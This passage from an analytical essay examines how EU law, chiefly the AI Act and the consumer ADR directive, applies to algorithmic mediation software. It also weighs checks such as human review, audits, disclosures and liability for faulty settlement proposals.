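Blind bidding also fails the Commission's second condition, because software that only compares two bids does not interpret facts or apply law. Such software may not be an AI system under the Act at all, since the definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and a fixed formula written by people infers very little. A blind-bidding site would therefore probably stay outside the category even if a court rejected paragraph 430 and every settlement on the site were directly enforceable.

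Systems that read the parties' accounts are harder to classify. The European Commission excludes tools that only retrieve legislation, search a file or put documented events in order. It includes tools that resolve ambiguities, draw legal conclusions or suggest how a precedent applies to the case. One of its examples is software that drafts decisions in small claims from structured data and templates.

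Applied to the systems described earlier, and assuming that an ADR body in the EU used them, the second condition would work out roughly like this:

| System | What it does | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Blind bidding | Compares two sums | Not met |
| Adjusted Winner | Divides items according to the parties' points | Not met |
| Adri | Summarises both accounts and writes terms, without legal analysis | Unclear |
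| amica | Estimates a property split, drawing on court decisions | Probably met |
| AI Arbitrator | Analyses the merits and drafts an award | Met |

Adri is an unclear case because it must interpret the facts before it can write terms, but it doesn't determine what the law requires. The Commission's draft uses the phrase "the facts and the law" without specifying whether interpreting the facts alone is enough.

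If Dyspute.ai added the estimate of claim strength that mediation providers have asked for, Adri would almost certainly meet the condition. In a scheme that binds traders, an ADR body could then avoid the high-risk duties by choosing software that takes no account of the law. A consumer without a lawyer might be better off with software that estimates the strength of her claim, if the estimate is good.

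The Commission would assess several programs together, including AI agents that coordinate with one another, if their joint output materially influences an individual decision. So a platform could not have one program interpret the evidence and another calculate the figure, then claim that neither materially influences the decision.

The Act also exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. A program that sorts incoming complaints by subject could qualify, but one that writes the settlement terms probably could not, because those terms are nearly the outcome itself. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and software that estimates how badly the tenant needs money might well be profiling.

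The high-risk category in point 8(a) doesn't include tools that the parties use for themselves. In paragraph 416, the Commission explains that parties to court cases and their lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. The same reasoning should apply to ADR. A landlord with 200 flats could use AI to estimate what each tenant would win and how little each would accept, and the software would not be high-risk under point 8(a).

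### Reactions to the draft, and when the duties begin

Arbitration specialists have mostly welcomed the distinction between binding and voluntary outcomes or not challenged it. *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), a post on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, calls it "a sensible distinction" and predicts that mediation will typically fall outside the high-risk rules. Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira had already written that forms of ADR other than arbitration often have no legal effects for the parties. They propose exempting commercial arbitration fully or partly from the high-risk rules.

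Sixteen arbitration institutions sent the Commission the SCC Arbitration Institute's *Joint submission of international arbitration institutions* (2026) on the last day of its consultation. They object to treating arbitration institutions as ADR bodies, because the institutions administer cases and the arbitrators decide them. They ask that organisations that only administer mediation not be treated as ADR bodies either. They don't challenge paragraph 430.

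This is weak evidence that paragraph 430 is right. The institutions mainly handle arbitration, which is in the category however mediation is classified, so they had little reason to test that paragraph. One signatory, the international division of the American Arbitration Association, also has its own AI tools to consider.

No final version of the guidelines seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a page on the European Commission's help site for the Act, described them as drafts awaiting formal adoption. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists no final text among November's developments. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), adoption has no formal timetable, and the guidelines will not be binding even when they are final. Only the Court of Justice can interpret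 the Act bindingly. In SCHUFA it read "decision" broadly to avoid a gap in protection, so it might also read "legal effects" more broadly than the Commission does.

There is still time for a correction, because the high-risk rules for Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval of the amending regulation that set this date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

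From the same date, some deployers will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (November 2026) invites comments on a questionnaire for this assessment until 15 January 2027. A public ombudsman whose software interprets complaints in binding proceedings might have to carry out such an assessment.

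High-risk status would help the tenant mainly by creating records. If she suspected that the software had misread her photographs, the logs might show what it did with them, and the documentation might show whether anyone had tested it on photographs. These records would not change her contract. Without high-risk status, the Act protects her much less, mainly by requiring that a system that interacts with people make clear that it is AI unless this is obvious.

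### What a consumer must learn before accepting

The consumer ADR directive, Directive 2013/11/EU, applies to a body that "proposes or imposes a solution" or helps the parties reach their own. The body must be on a national list of ADR entities that meet the directive's standards, and the dispute must be between a consumer and a trader over a sale or a service.

The directive does not cover the tenant if her landlord is a private individual. If the landlord is a company, coverage depends on whether national law treats her tenancy as a service. The lamp buyer's case is clearer, so suppose she takes her complaint to a listed ADR body whose software proposes 20 euros.

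Article 9 of the 2013 directive deals with this moment. Before she agrees, the body has to tell her that

- she is free to accept or refuse the proposal
- taking part doesn't stop her from going to court
- the proposal may differ from what a court would decide
- accepting has particular legal effects, which the body must explain.

The dispute resolution body must also give the consumer a reasonable time to think, and let her leave the procedure at any stage if she is dissatisfied with how it works. The trader has the same rights, except where national law requires it to take part or binds it to any proposal the consumer accepts.

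These duties address several of the problems with acceptance. A proposal that appears on Friday afternoon and expires at midnight hardly gives anyone reasonable time to think. A body that shows the buyer only a figure and two buttons breaks the directive, because she has to know that accepting will end her claim.

The warning about courts is of limited use because it only tells consumers that a proposal may differ from the likely award, not by how much or in which direction. Article 9 doesn't require anyone to estimate the award, so the body can show every consumer the same sentence, whether the proposal is 20 euros too low or 20 euros too high.

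Article 11 gives consumers stronger protection, but only against imposed solutions. A body that imposes an outcome can't deprive a consumer of rights that a contract can't legally remove, such as those EU consumer law gives buyers of faulty goods. If the lamp is faulty and the law entitles the buyer to her 50 euros, such a body can't order her to settle for 20, but a body that only proposes solutions can suggest 20, and Article 11 doesn't protect her if she accepts.

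This difference makes sense because, although sellers can't make buyers give up these rights in advance, people need to be able to compromise once a fault has come up. The trader may say that the buyer dropped the lamp, and she may prefer 20 euros today to an argument about it. If every proposal had to give her the full 50, the body could offer traders nothing in return for settling. But this reasoning holds only if the buyer knows she has rights that she would give up by accepting.

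### Notice and human review from September 2028

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) amends the 2013 directive to deal with automation. EAPIL's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes* notes that it entered into force on 19 January 2026. Member states have until 20 March 2028 to adopt the national laws it requires and must apply them from 20 September 2028.

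The new Article 5(2)(d) requires ADR bodies that use automated means in their decision-making process to tell the parties in advance, clearly and in an easily accessible way. They must also let either party ask for a natural person from the body to review the outcome, and inform the parties of this right. The reviewer must meet the directive's requirements for expertise, independence and impartiality.

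Under Recital 21, the decision-making process includes actions that "influence" decisions about whether to take a case or how to resolve the dispute, but not purely administrative or technical tasks. This is a much lower threshold than the "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. If a program drafts a proposal and an employee edits it, the program has influenced the outcome, and the parties can still ask for a review.

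An ADR body that only proposes terms still seems to make a decision about the outcome under this wording, because it chooses what to propose and its procedures exist to propose solutions. The body might argue that only the parties decide. But even if the only real decision is the buyer's choice to accept, the software influenced that choice by proposing 20 euros.

The directive also refers to "automated means" rather than AI. The Commission confirms in its draft AI Act guidelines that these safeguards extend to technology outside that Act. A listed body that used blind bidding would therefore probably owe its users notice and review, although with a simple midpoint formula the reviewer could check little beyond the arithmetic.

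| | AI Act, as the draft guidelines read it | Consumer ADR directive, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | Any automated means |
| Proposals the parties can refuse | Usually outside | Covered |
| Employee checks the software's work | Doesn't change the classification | Parties can still ask for review |
| Who has the duties | Providers and deployers | Listed ADR bodies |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 | 20 September 2028 |

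The amended directive doesn't let consumers opt out of automation. They can submit their complaint and take part on paper, but a body could type a paper complaint into the same software. The directive also doesn't require the reviewer to be uninvolved in the original proposal, so a small body might send the case back to the employee who approved that proposal.

The directive assumes that people are in charge, because it requires member states to ensure that the natural persons responsible for dispute resolution know enough about it and have a general understanding of law. A company with only software and engineers would have trouble getting onto a national list, even if its proposals were excellent.

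ADR bodies may also bundle similar cases, provided that they tell the consumers and that the people in charge know enough to handle such cases. For example, if a body handled 200 passengers' claims over a cancelled flight together and its software got the airline's obligations wrong, it could send all 200 the same bad proposal. But one passenger's request for review could expose the mistake in all 200 cases, which is less likely when each case is handled separately. The directive contains no explicit rule on whether the other 199 passengers would benefit from that review.

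### Review after both sides have accepted

The buyer has a right to a review of "the outcome of the ADR procedure". In ordinary language, when a procedure ends in a settlement, the settlement is the outcome. So on a literal reading, the buyer can ask for a review only after she and the trader have accepted the 20-euro settlement, when a reviewer can do least about it.

If the reviewer concludes that the buyer should have received 50 euros, that conclusion is only an opinion, because an employee can't change a settlement that is already final. The same limit applies to human intervention under Article 22. The trader might pay more to protect its reputation, and the body might correct its software, but the buyer has no right to either.

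An ADR body could avoid this by making acceptance provisional. For example, its rules could let a settlement take effect after 14 days only if nobody has asked for a review by then. But the rules must also specify what happens to the 20 euros if the reviewer recommends 50 and the trader refuses.

If the original agreement survives, a trader who cares only about money has no reason to accept the new proposal, because refusing costs it 20 euros and accepting costs it 50. The review would then produce only an opinion.

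If the original agreement lapses, the trader has to compare the new proposal with having no settlement. Suppose the buyer had accepted 20 euros and the trader would pay up to 35 to settle the complaint. A revised proposal of 30 euros would succeed and leave the buyer 10 euros better off, but a proposal of 50 would fail and she would lose the 20 she had accepted. The reviewer, like the original software, cannot get the buyer more than the trader is willing to pay.

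The trader can also ask for a review, because the directive gives that right to "the parties" and not only to consumers. Under provisional acceptance, a trader who regretted offering 20 euros could use a request to delay payment or reopen the bargaining. National rules could discourage this by keeping the trader bound while the consumer's request is pending.

Human review before acceptance avoids most of these difficulties. A buyer who is offered 20 euros asks for a person to review the proposal, and the deadline for accepting pauses until that person answers. If the reviewer changes the figure, no contract has to be undone. This would also fit Article 9, because the buyer would get the reviewer's view while she is still considering the proposal. It requires treating the proposal as the "outcome", which is a broad reading of the word, but a proposal is the only outcome that the ADR body itself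 produces. Member states can write this reading into national law, since the directive sets minimum standards.

Review would have the most effect where the trader has agreed in advance to honour whatever the consumer accepts. If the reviewer raises the proposal to 50 euros and the buyer accepts, the trader owes her 50 euros. The Commission's draft guidelines would also treat this outcome as having legal effects. From September 2028, the buyer could therefore benefit from both laws if the software interprets facts and law.

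### Platforms outside both laws

Most of the platforms described earlier are unlikely to be covered by both laws, and some are covered by neither. The two companies that settled for 80,000 euros are outside the ADR directive because it doesn't apply to disputes between traders. The AI Act's category isn't limited to consumers or individuals, but paragraph 430 would normally exclude the companies' voluntary settlement. The tenant with a private landlord and someone who buys a used bicycle from a neighbour are in the same position.

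The recital's condition about legal effects applies to ADR bodies, not to courts. Software that a court used to analyse claims for its judges could therefore be high-risk even if most of the cases later settled. If the software only helped the parties settle among themselves, the court could argue that the software wasn't assisting a judge with a judicial task. The ADR directive excludes a judge's attempts to settle a case during court proceedings.

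Marketplaces' own complaint systems are the largest gap. The 2013 directive excludes complaint systems run by the trader and direct negotiation between consumer and trader. A marketplace that handles disputes between its buyers and independent sellers does more than answer complaints about its own goods, but the directive applies to it only if it is on a national list. A company can usually avoid the directive's duties by not applying to be listed.

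The marketplace probably isn't an ADR body under the AI Act either. The Commission describes these bodies as impartial and uses the ADR directive's list as a guide for consumer disputes. Its broader examples include arbitration institutions, mediation centres and equality bodies, but not marketplaces. If the marketplace can impose a refund, as eBay could, the outcome is much closer to adjudication and the argument for including it is stronger. If its software only proposes 20 euros and waits for both parties to accept, paragraph 430 is a further obstacle.

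The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has separate rules for disputes about whether a platform was right to remove a user's post, but those rules don't cover disputes over faulty products, such as a lamp.

A buyer who refuses the marketplace's 20 euros can still take the trader to a listed ADR body. Under the 2025 amendments, the trader can't block her from doing so by adding disproportionate steps to its own complaint procedure. A trader in the EU must normally tell the body within 20 working days whether it will take part, or within 30 in complex cases. It can refuse unless national law or an earlier promise obliges it to take part. If the buyer accepted the 20 euros before she learned that such bodies exist, she has already settled the claim she would have brought.

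## Checks that could catch a bad outcome both sides accepted

Appeals, ombudsman reviews and data protection investigations mostly start with a complaint. After both sides accept a proposal, usually nobody complains. The landlord who paid 640 euros on a 1,300-euro debt is content, and the tenant doesn't know that anything went wrong. Colin Rule, who ran eBay's dispute system, warns platform designers in slides from Santa Clara Law (2026) that "it's easy to build an online kangaroo court". If users leave such a platform satisfied, a check has to begin without a complaint or give the tenant enough information to make one.

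### Human review before acceptance, after it, or by sampling

A platform could have an employee read every file before the proposal goes out. The employee might notice that the software overlooked the dates on the tenant's photographs and raise the proposal from 640 to 690 euros. She couldn't go above 705 euros, because the landlord would refuse. If her time costs 80 euros an hour, a half-hour review costs 40 euros, nearly a third of the 130 euros the settlement is worth to the two parties together.

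Review after acceptance costs less if only the people who ask for it get it. But a tenant who thinks 640 euros is fair won't ask, even where she has a legal right to a review. The landlord also has a contract by then, so a platform could leave the settlement in place and set up a compensation fund. If a later review found a fault in the software, the platform would pay the tenant the 50 euros she lost. If this happened in 1% of disputes, the fund would cost an average of 50 cents per dispute, plus the cost of finding the faults.

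A platform can review a random sample of proposals without anyone asking for a review. If the software gets 2% of its proposals badly wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the reviewers recognise only half of the bad proposals they read, they need a sample of about 300 for the same chance of finding one. When they find a fault, people outside the sample benefit only if the platform then looks for the same fault in their cases.

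### Whether people correct algorithms

All three kinds of review assume that a person can tell when the software is wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on this assumption and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security and letting agencies and software vendors blame the overseer for a faulty tool. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public could then review this justification.

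Much of the evidence comes from criminal courts. In an experiment by Green and Chen, participants read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, the score made participants' predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's own. In another laboratory study, algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases.

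Working judges are less passive. In one trial the review describes, judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several newer studies also report frequent overrides. Some judges did better than the algorithm. But other research found that a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status predicted when judges departed from its advice, so an override can introduce bias as well as remove it.

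People also find it hard to check software that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging such an AI system's output and concludes that giving them useful help is difficult. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

These results may not apply fully to settlements. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks. But a settlement reviewer probably has a harder job than the people in the bail studies, because a court eventually learns whether a released defendant returned, while the reviewer never finds out what a judge would have awarded the tenant.

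Overseers' working conditions matter too. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on overseers who have many cases and a tight schedule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and ensuring that overrides don't count against them when their employer measures how fast they work.

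A platform could go further and add 20 deliberately faulty proposals to the reviewers' queue each month. If reviewers catch only four, the platform learns that its human review is close to worthless without waiting for a tenant to complain. It could also ask reviewers to write down their own figure before they see the software's, so that they aren't influenced by the 640.

### Time to think

A reflection period lets a party accept a proposal and still change her mind. American law already requires one for some settlements. A worker who signs away an age discrimination claim on leaving a job must normally have 21 days to consider the offer and another 7 to cancel after signing. In Florida's mediation scheme for home insurance claims, the policyholder can cancel a settlement within three business days, unless she has cashed the insurer's cheque.

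This check protects against haste and against deadlines that a platform sets to get more acceptances. It helps an uninformed tenant only if she uses the time to ask someone. The right can also easily fail to protect the people who need it. Under the Florida exception, a policyholder who is short of money will lose the right by cashing the cheque. The tenant who has to pay a new deposit on Monday has the same problem. She would need to receive the 640 euros at once and still be able to withdraw by sending them back, but the landlord would then bear the risk that she had spent them.

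A reflection period costs the platform almost nothing, but a landlord who knows that the tenant may still withdraw will probably pay a little less. If the landlord could withdraw too, he could reopen the bargaining, so it makes more sense to give the period only to the tenant when the landlord is a repeat player and the tenant has a single dispute. Nobody seems to have tested either version with an algorithmic mediator.

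### Showing the legal benchmark beside the proposal

The tenant could judge the 640-euro proposal much better if the screen also showed that a court would probably award 1,300. But that number alone might mislead her into holding out for 900, which the landlord won't pay, and she could end up with nothing or with a lawsuit worth 575 on average. She also needs to see her chance of winning, the cost of suing and the average value of the lawsuit that follows from them.

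A tenant who had put her chance of winning at 40% would no longer accept 150 euros after seeing all four numbers. If the landlord sees them too and decides that she is now 80% likely to sue instead of 60%, the most he will pay rises from 705 to 940 euros, and the midpoint rises from 640 to 757.50. In that case the information gains her more than any human reviewer could have within the old range.

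Singapore's Motor Accident Claims Online service similarly lets people estimate liability and damages before they negotiate. Road accidents suit this approach because the same kinds of collisions happen often and courts have published guidelines on them. An estimate for an unusual contract dispute would be much less reliable.

A bad estimate may be worse than none. If the platform told the tenant that a court would award 1,040 euros, 20% too little, suing would seem worth only 380, and she might gladly take 400. In *AI in Mediation. the Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, a mediator rates AI estimates of litigation risk and settlement ranges as high-risk, and advises identifying the assumptions and avoiding false precision. A platform could show a range, such as 1,000 to 1,400 euros, and the two or three facts it depends on.

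### Saying what the software optimises, and who pays

A short notice to the tenant could read: "This software looks for an amount you will both accept. It does not assess your legal rights. Your landlord pays our fee." The notice would cost almost nothing and would correct the natural misunderstanding that a neutral figure is an estimate of what she is owed.

The standards of the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR), last revised in 2022, already require platforms to disclose the "role and magnitude" of technology's influence on the options and the outcome. They also require conflicts of interest to be disclosed before the process starts. But stating a language model's purpose isn't enough, because its developers may have instructed it to be fair and then chosen, out of five versions, the one whose proposals people accepted most often. The disclosure should therefore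 include the measure they used to choose the version.

This check helps only if the tenant can act on the information. If her landlord chose the platform and she can't afford to sue, knowing who pays the fee doesn't give her a better alternative.

### Court approval and independent advice

In England, a settlement of a claim by a child, or by an adult who lacks the mental capacity to conduct a case, doesn't bind that person until a court approves it. The judge normally sees a lawyer's opinion on what the claim is worth, so somebody compares the terms with a legal benchmark before they become final. Because these people can't judge a proposal for themselves, neither their own acceptance nor a parent's on their behalf can replace an outside check.

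Extending judicial approval to every tenant's settlement isn't realistic. If a judge needed 15 minutes for each of 10,000 settlements, approval would take 2,500 hours. Judges who hurried would also be prone to agree uncritically, as other human reviewers are.

Independent advice is a cheaper check. In British employment law, most settlement agreements in which an employee gives up statutory rights are valid only if an independent adviser has explained them to the employee. The employer usually pays for the advice. A platform could similarly pay a tenants' association for a ten-minute call with the user when a claim is large or the user reports an urgent need for money. The call would catch low settlement figures and misunderstandings about the release, provided the adviser doesn't get most of their income from the platform.

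### Records for a later challenge

If the tenant does become suspicious, she needs to know what the software did. A useful record contains everything the parties submitted, each proposal and vote, the exact text on the screen, the version of the model and the instructions it received. An expert can then rerun the case with the photographs read correctly. Storage is cheap, and the records should last at least until the tenant's time to sue runs out, normally six years for a contract claim in England.

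The main drawback of keeping case records is the loss of privacy. Mc Laughin (2026), in slides for UNCITRAL, describes MAIA, an AI tool for mediators that deletes data after five minutes of inactivity. This protects parties who upload private documents well, and professionals check MAIA's output before anyone uses it. But an algorithmic mediator that deleted its data as quickly would destroy the only evidence of a fault. A platform could instead encrypt old cases and let only an auditor, a court or the parties open them, although mediation confidentiality may still keep some of the contents out of court.

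### An audit across many settlements

An audit can find a pattern that no single file reveals. The following example is hypothetical.

A platform randomly selects 400 settled disputes in which the claimant had a lawyer and 400 in which the claimant had none. Experienced lawyers read each file without seeing the settlement and estimate what a court would have awarded. The auditor then divides the settlement by that estimate. The tenant's ratio would be 640/1,300, or 0.49.

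Suppose the average share is 0.62 for represented claimants and 0.57 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in both groups. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.30²/400 + 0.30²/400) ≈ 0.021.

The five-point gap is about 2.4 times its standard error. If there were no real difference between the two groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large in fewer than one audit in fifty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one point to nine. On a claim of 1,300 euros, five points equals 65 euros.

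So a measured gap of five points would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. But when the true gap is five points, random variation would push the measured gap below that threshold in about a third of such audits. To reduce this to one in five, the auditor would need about 565 disputes in each group.

Acceptance rates also rise when people's alternatives get worse, so they can't replace the benchmark. Comparing groups' average settlements in euros doesn't work either, because their claims may differ in size. Suppose represented claimants receive an average of 1,240 euros on claims averaging 2,000, and unrepresented claimants receive 741 on claims averaging 1,300. Most of the 499-euro difference comes from the size of the claims.

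The benchmark can hide a gap between people with and without lawyers. People without lawyers often leave out useful evidence, so the experts may undervalue their claims. If the experts value a 1,300-euro claim at 1,170 euros, a settlement of 741 euros counts as 63% of the claim's value instead of 57%, and the unrepresented group seems to be doing slightly better than the represented one. The experts should therefore be able to ask for missing documents, at least in part of the sample.

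Even if claimants with lawyers settle for more than those without, the software may not be the cause. Lawyers may take only strong cases, or their clients may be better able to refuse a proposal. The auditor could have someone rewrite the unrepresented claimants' accounts in a lawyer's style, without changing any facts, and run the software on both versions. If the proposals rise, the software is responding to style. The auditor should also check each group's average, because comparing the groups would miss the problem if both settled for 30% of what they were owed. The audit should include people who dropped out before a proposal.

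*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that system-level monitoring like this works at scale but detects harm to individuals late. Here, all 800 claimants have settled by the time the audit is finished.

### Parties who come back, and parties who pay

A landlord with 200 flats can learn how the software behaves. Suppose he discovers that after one refusal it usually lowers its next proposal by 20 euros. If this works in 200 disputes, he saves 4,000 euros. Each tenant uses the software once and loses 20 euros without knowing it.

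The landlord may also choose the platform. If one platform tends to propose 640 euros and its competitor 600, he saves 8,000 euros over 200 disputes by switching. If landlords keep moving to the platform with lower proposals, lower proposals will prevail, even if both companies adjust their software in good faith and intend no bias.

An audit could compare settlements, as a share of the benchmark, between a landlord's early and late disputes. With only 50 disputes in each group, the standard error would be six percentage points, so the audit couldn't reliably detect a five-point decline. The auditor would have to pool disputes from about eight such landlords to match the precision of the example above.

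ICANN's *ODR Standards of Practice* asks for more transparency when a platform deals with repeat players, and says that the neutral should, where feasible, have no stake in whether the case settles. A platform that earns a fee only when both parties accept has such a stake. A flat fee per case removes it, but the landlord can still take his business elsewhere, so the platform is still under pressure to please him. To remove that pressure as well, a public body or a tenants' and landlords' association would have to choose the platform jointly.

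### Who is liable for a faulty proposal

Suppose the records show that the software missed the dates on the tenant's photographs and would otherwise have proposed 690 euros. Both sides would have accepted that amount, so the mistake cost her 50 euros. She could try to recover the money from three parties.

The tenant's best claim is probably against the platform, because she has a contract with it and it chose the model, wrote the instructions and was responsible for testing the result. Its terms may exclude liability, though consumer law limits such clauses. The platform also can't easily blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. But that case was about a false statement, and a tenant who saw only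 a low figure has to show that the platform failed to take reasonable care.

A claim against the company that supplied the language model would be harder, because the tenant has no contract with it and courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026, but it allows compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a settlement that was too low. The platform might recover something from its supplier under the contract between them.

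A supervising mediator may also owe the parties reasonable care, unless the law grants her immunity, as some American courts do for mediators they appoint. Under professional guidance from ICODR and the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR), summarised in UMass Amherst (2026), practitioners remain responsible for decisions they make with AI's help. How this applies is clear enough for a mediator who adopts the software's figure as her own, but less clear for someone who oversees hundreds of Adri cases and never opened the one in question.

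Dividing the duties between these parties can leave gaps. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for helping overseers stay aware that they may trust it too much. But workload and incentives also cause overtrust, and the organisation using the system controls both. With an algorithmic mediator, the mediation provider decides how many cases each overseer handles, whatever warnings the software company puts on the dashboard.

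The simplest rule would make the platform liable to the parties first and let it recover from the others. Even then, no tenant will sue over 50 euros, so the threat of a lawsuit becomes serious only when someone can combine claims. EU law lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of a group when a company breaks certain consumer or data protection rules.

### What the checks cost, and who may lose a remedy

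Each of these checks makes a cheap process more expensive. The objection is that without a cheap process, many of the claims would get no remedy at all. A report for the International Chamber of Commerce, quoted in NCTDR's *Cyberweek 2026* (2026), defines a low-value dispute as one that costs more to resolve than the claim is expected to bring in. APEC's *Study on Best Practices in Using ODR*, written for the Asia-Pacific trade forum, recommends algorithmic tools that help businesses settle without a neutral third party. UNCITRAL's 2016 notes warn against costs, delays and burdens out of proportion to the amount at stake.

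The buyer of the faulty lamp shows how strong this objection can be. She would never sue over 50 euros, and the trader will pay at most 35 to end her complaint. If the parties had to pay 40 euros for a compulsory review, more than the whole bargain is worth, she would get nothing instead of perhaps 17.50.

The objection is much weaker against checks whose cost a platform can spread. For a hypothetical platform with 20,000 disputes a year and reviewers at 80 euros an hour, the figures would be roughly these:

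| Check | Yearly cost | Per dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of review for every proposal | 800,000 euros | 40 euros |
| The same review for the 5% who ask | 40,000 euros | 2 euros |
| The same review for a random 300 | 12,000 euros | 0.60 euros |
| An audit of 800 files, one hour each | 64,000 euros | 3.20 euros |

An audit cost of 3.20 euros is significant in a dispute over a 20-euro parcel, so a marketplace might audit only every third year. A new platform with 500 disputes couldn't afford its own audit and would have to share one with other platforms. But if one uncorrected fault took 50 euros from each of 2,000 tenants, they would lose 100,000 euros in total, more than the audit costs.

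Human review of every small dispute therefore seems hard to justify, but any large platform can afford notices, records and occasional audits. A platform could reserve human review for large claims, urgent cases and proposals far below an automated estimate of the likely award. A second AI model could make that estimate cheaply, though it might make the same mistakes as the mediating model if both came from the same supplier.

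### What the professional standards require

Organisations have written many standards for online dispute resolution, and nearly all are voluntary.

| Text | Applies to | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL notes (2016) | Small cross-border sales and service disputes | Explicit, informed consent; disclosure of ties to vendors; possibly outcome statistics |
| Council of Europe guidelines (2021) | Courts | Notice that AI is involved; reasons; review by a judge of purely automated decisions |
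| ICODR standards (2022) | Platforms and practitioners | Audits that users can see; human oversight of the path to the outcome |
| IBA guidelines (2025) | Generative AI in mediation | Safeguards for party autonomy, confidentiality and neutrality |

The guidelines in the Council of Europe's *Online Dispute Resolution Mechanisms in Civil and Administrative Court Proceedings* (2021) give users the most protection, including continuous monitoring of the system, but they cover mediation only if a country chooses to extend them. Even then, the right to have a judge review a purely automated decision would be hard to apply to terms the parties accepted.

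The ICODR standards come closest to the audit described above. They require auditors to identify their metrics and state how accurate they are, but the platform can choose the metric. A platform that measured only acceptance rates, and disclosed this, could probably claim to comply. Platforms certify themselves, and ICODR says that listing them is not an endorsement. The International Organization for Standardization adopted the nine principles in 2025 for e-commerce disputes. According to UMass Amherst, ICODR's then president described the aim as openness about technology and making sure "that a human can step in if necessary", but when both sides accept a proposal, no one may see a need for that.

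Newer texts mostly address human mediators who use AI. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) exclude software that follows fixed rules, such as a blind-bidding formula. Slaw's column applies the guidelines to mediators' proposals and advises mediators to use AI only for private preparation and never to present its figures as neutral, fair or authoritative, which is nearly the opposite of what an algorithmic mediator does. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) tells British family mediators to check outputs manually and get their clients' consent.

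The experts who advised UNCITRAL in January 2026 proposed stricter rules for dedicated platforms, requiring public audit results, anonymised outcome statistics and information about how much control people and software each have. Even these rules would not require anyone to compare outcomes with what a court would have awarded. The experts also want parties to be able to opt out when a dispute is too complex or valuable for a fast online process. Thirty of the 36 governments that answered a questionnaire were interested in further work. At its July 2026 session, UNCITRAL decided to work in this area, but its announcement gave no details.

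### Courts in England, China and Singapore

Prince, in *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice*, explains that since *Churchill v Merthyr Tydfil* (2023) English judges may order parties to take part in alternative dispute resolution. The order must leave them free to go back to court, so a judge could perhaps send the tenant to an algorithmic mediator but couldn't make her accept 640 euros. Prince warns that AI, unlike a mediator with professional duties, can't be assumed to be neutral. England's official guidance on AI (listed in Jhangiani, 2026) is for judges and doesn't regulate what a private platform proposes. By contrast, the Virginia Judicial System's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* tells mediators to let parties leave a mediation if any use of technology makes them uncomfortable.

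China's Supreme People's Court set firmer limits in December 2022. Under its opinion on AI in the courts, AI may assist judges but never decide in their place, its results are only for reference, and users may stop dealing with it at any time. Parties to a people's mediation, a state-supported form of community mediation, can ask a court to confirm their agreement so that it becomes enforceable, which gives a judge a chance to review the terms. Commercial AI services face separate rules, and Mc Laughin mentions security assessments and the labelling of AI content.

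Singapore relies more on the people who use the tools. Under a 2024 guide, its courts allow parties to prepare documents with generative AI but hold them responsible for the content. The Singapore Mediation Centre's *SMC Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) offers mediators a sample statement promising that they assess AI outputs independently and don't treat them as final authority, but a platform without a human mediator has nobody to make that promise.
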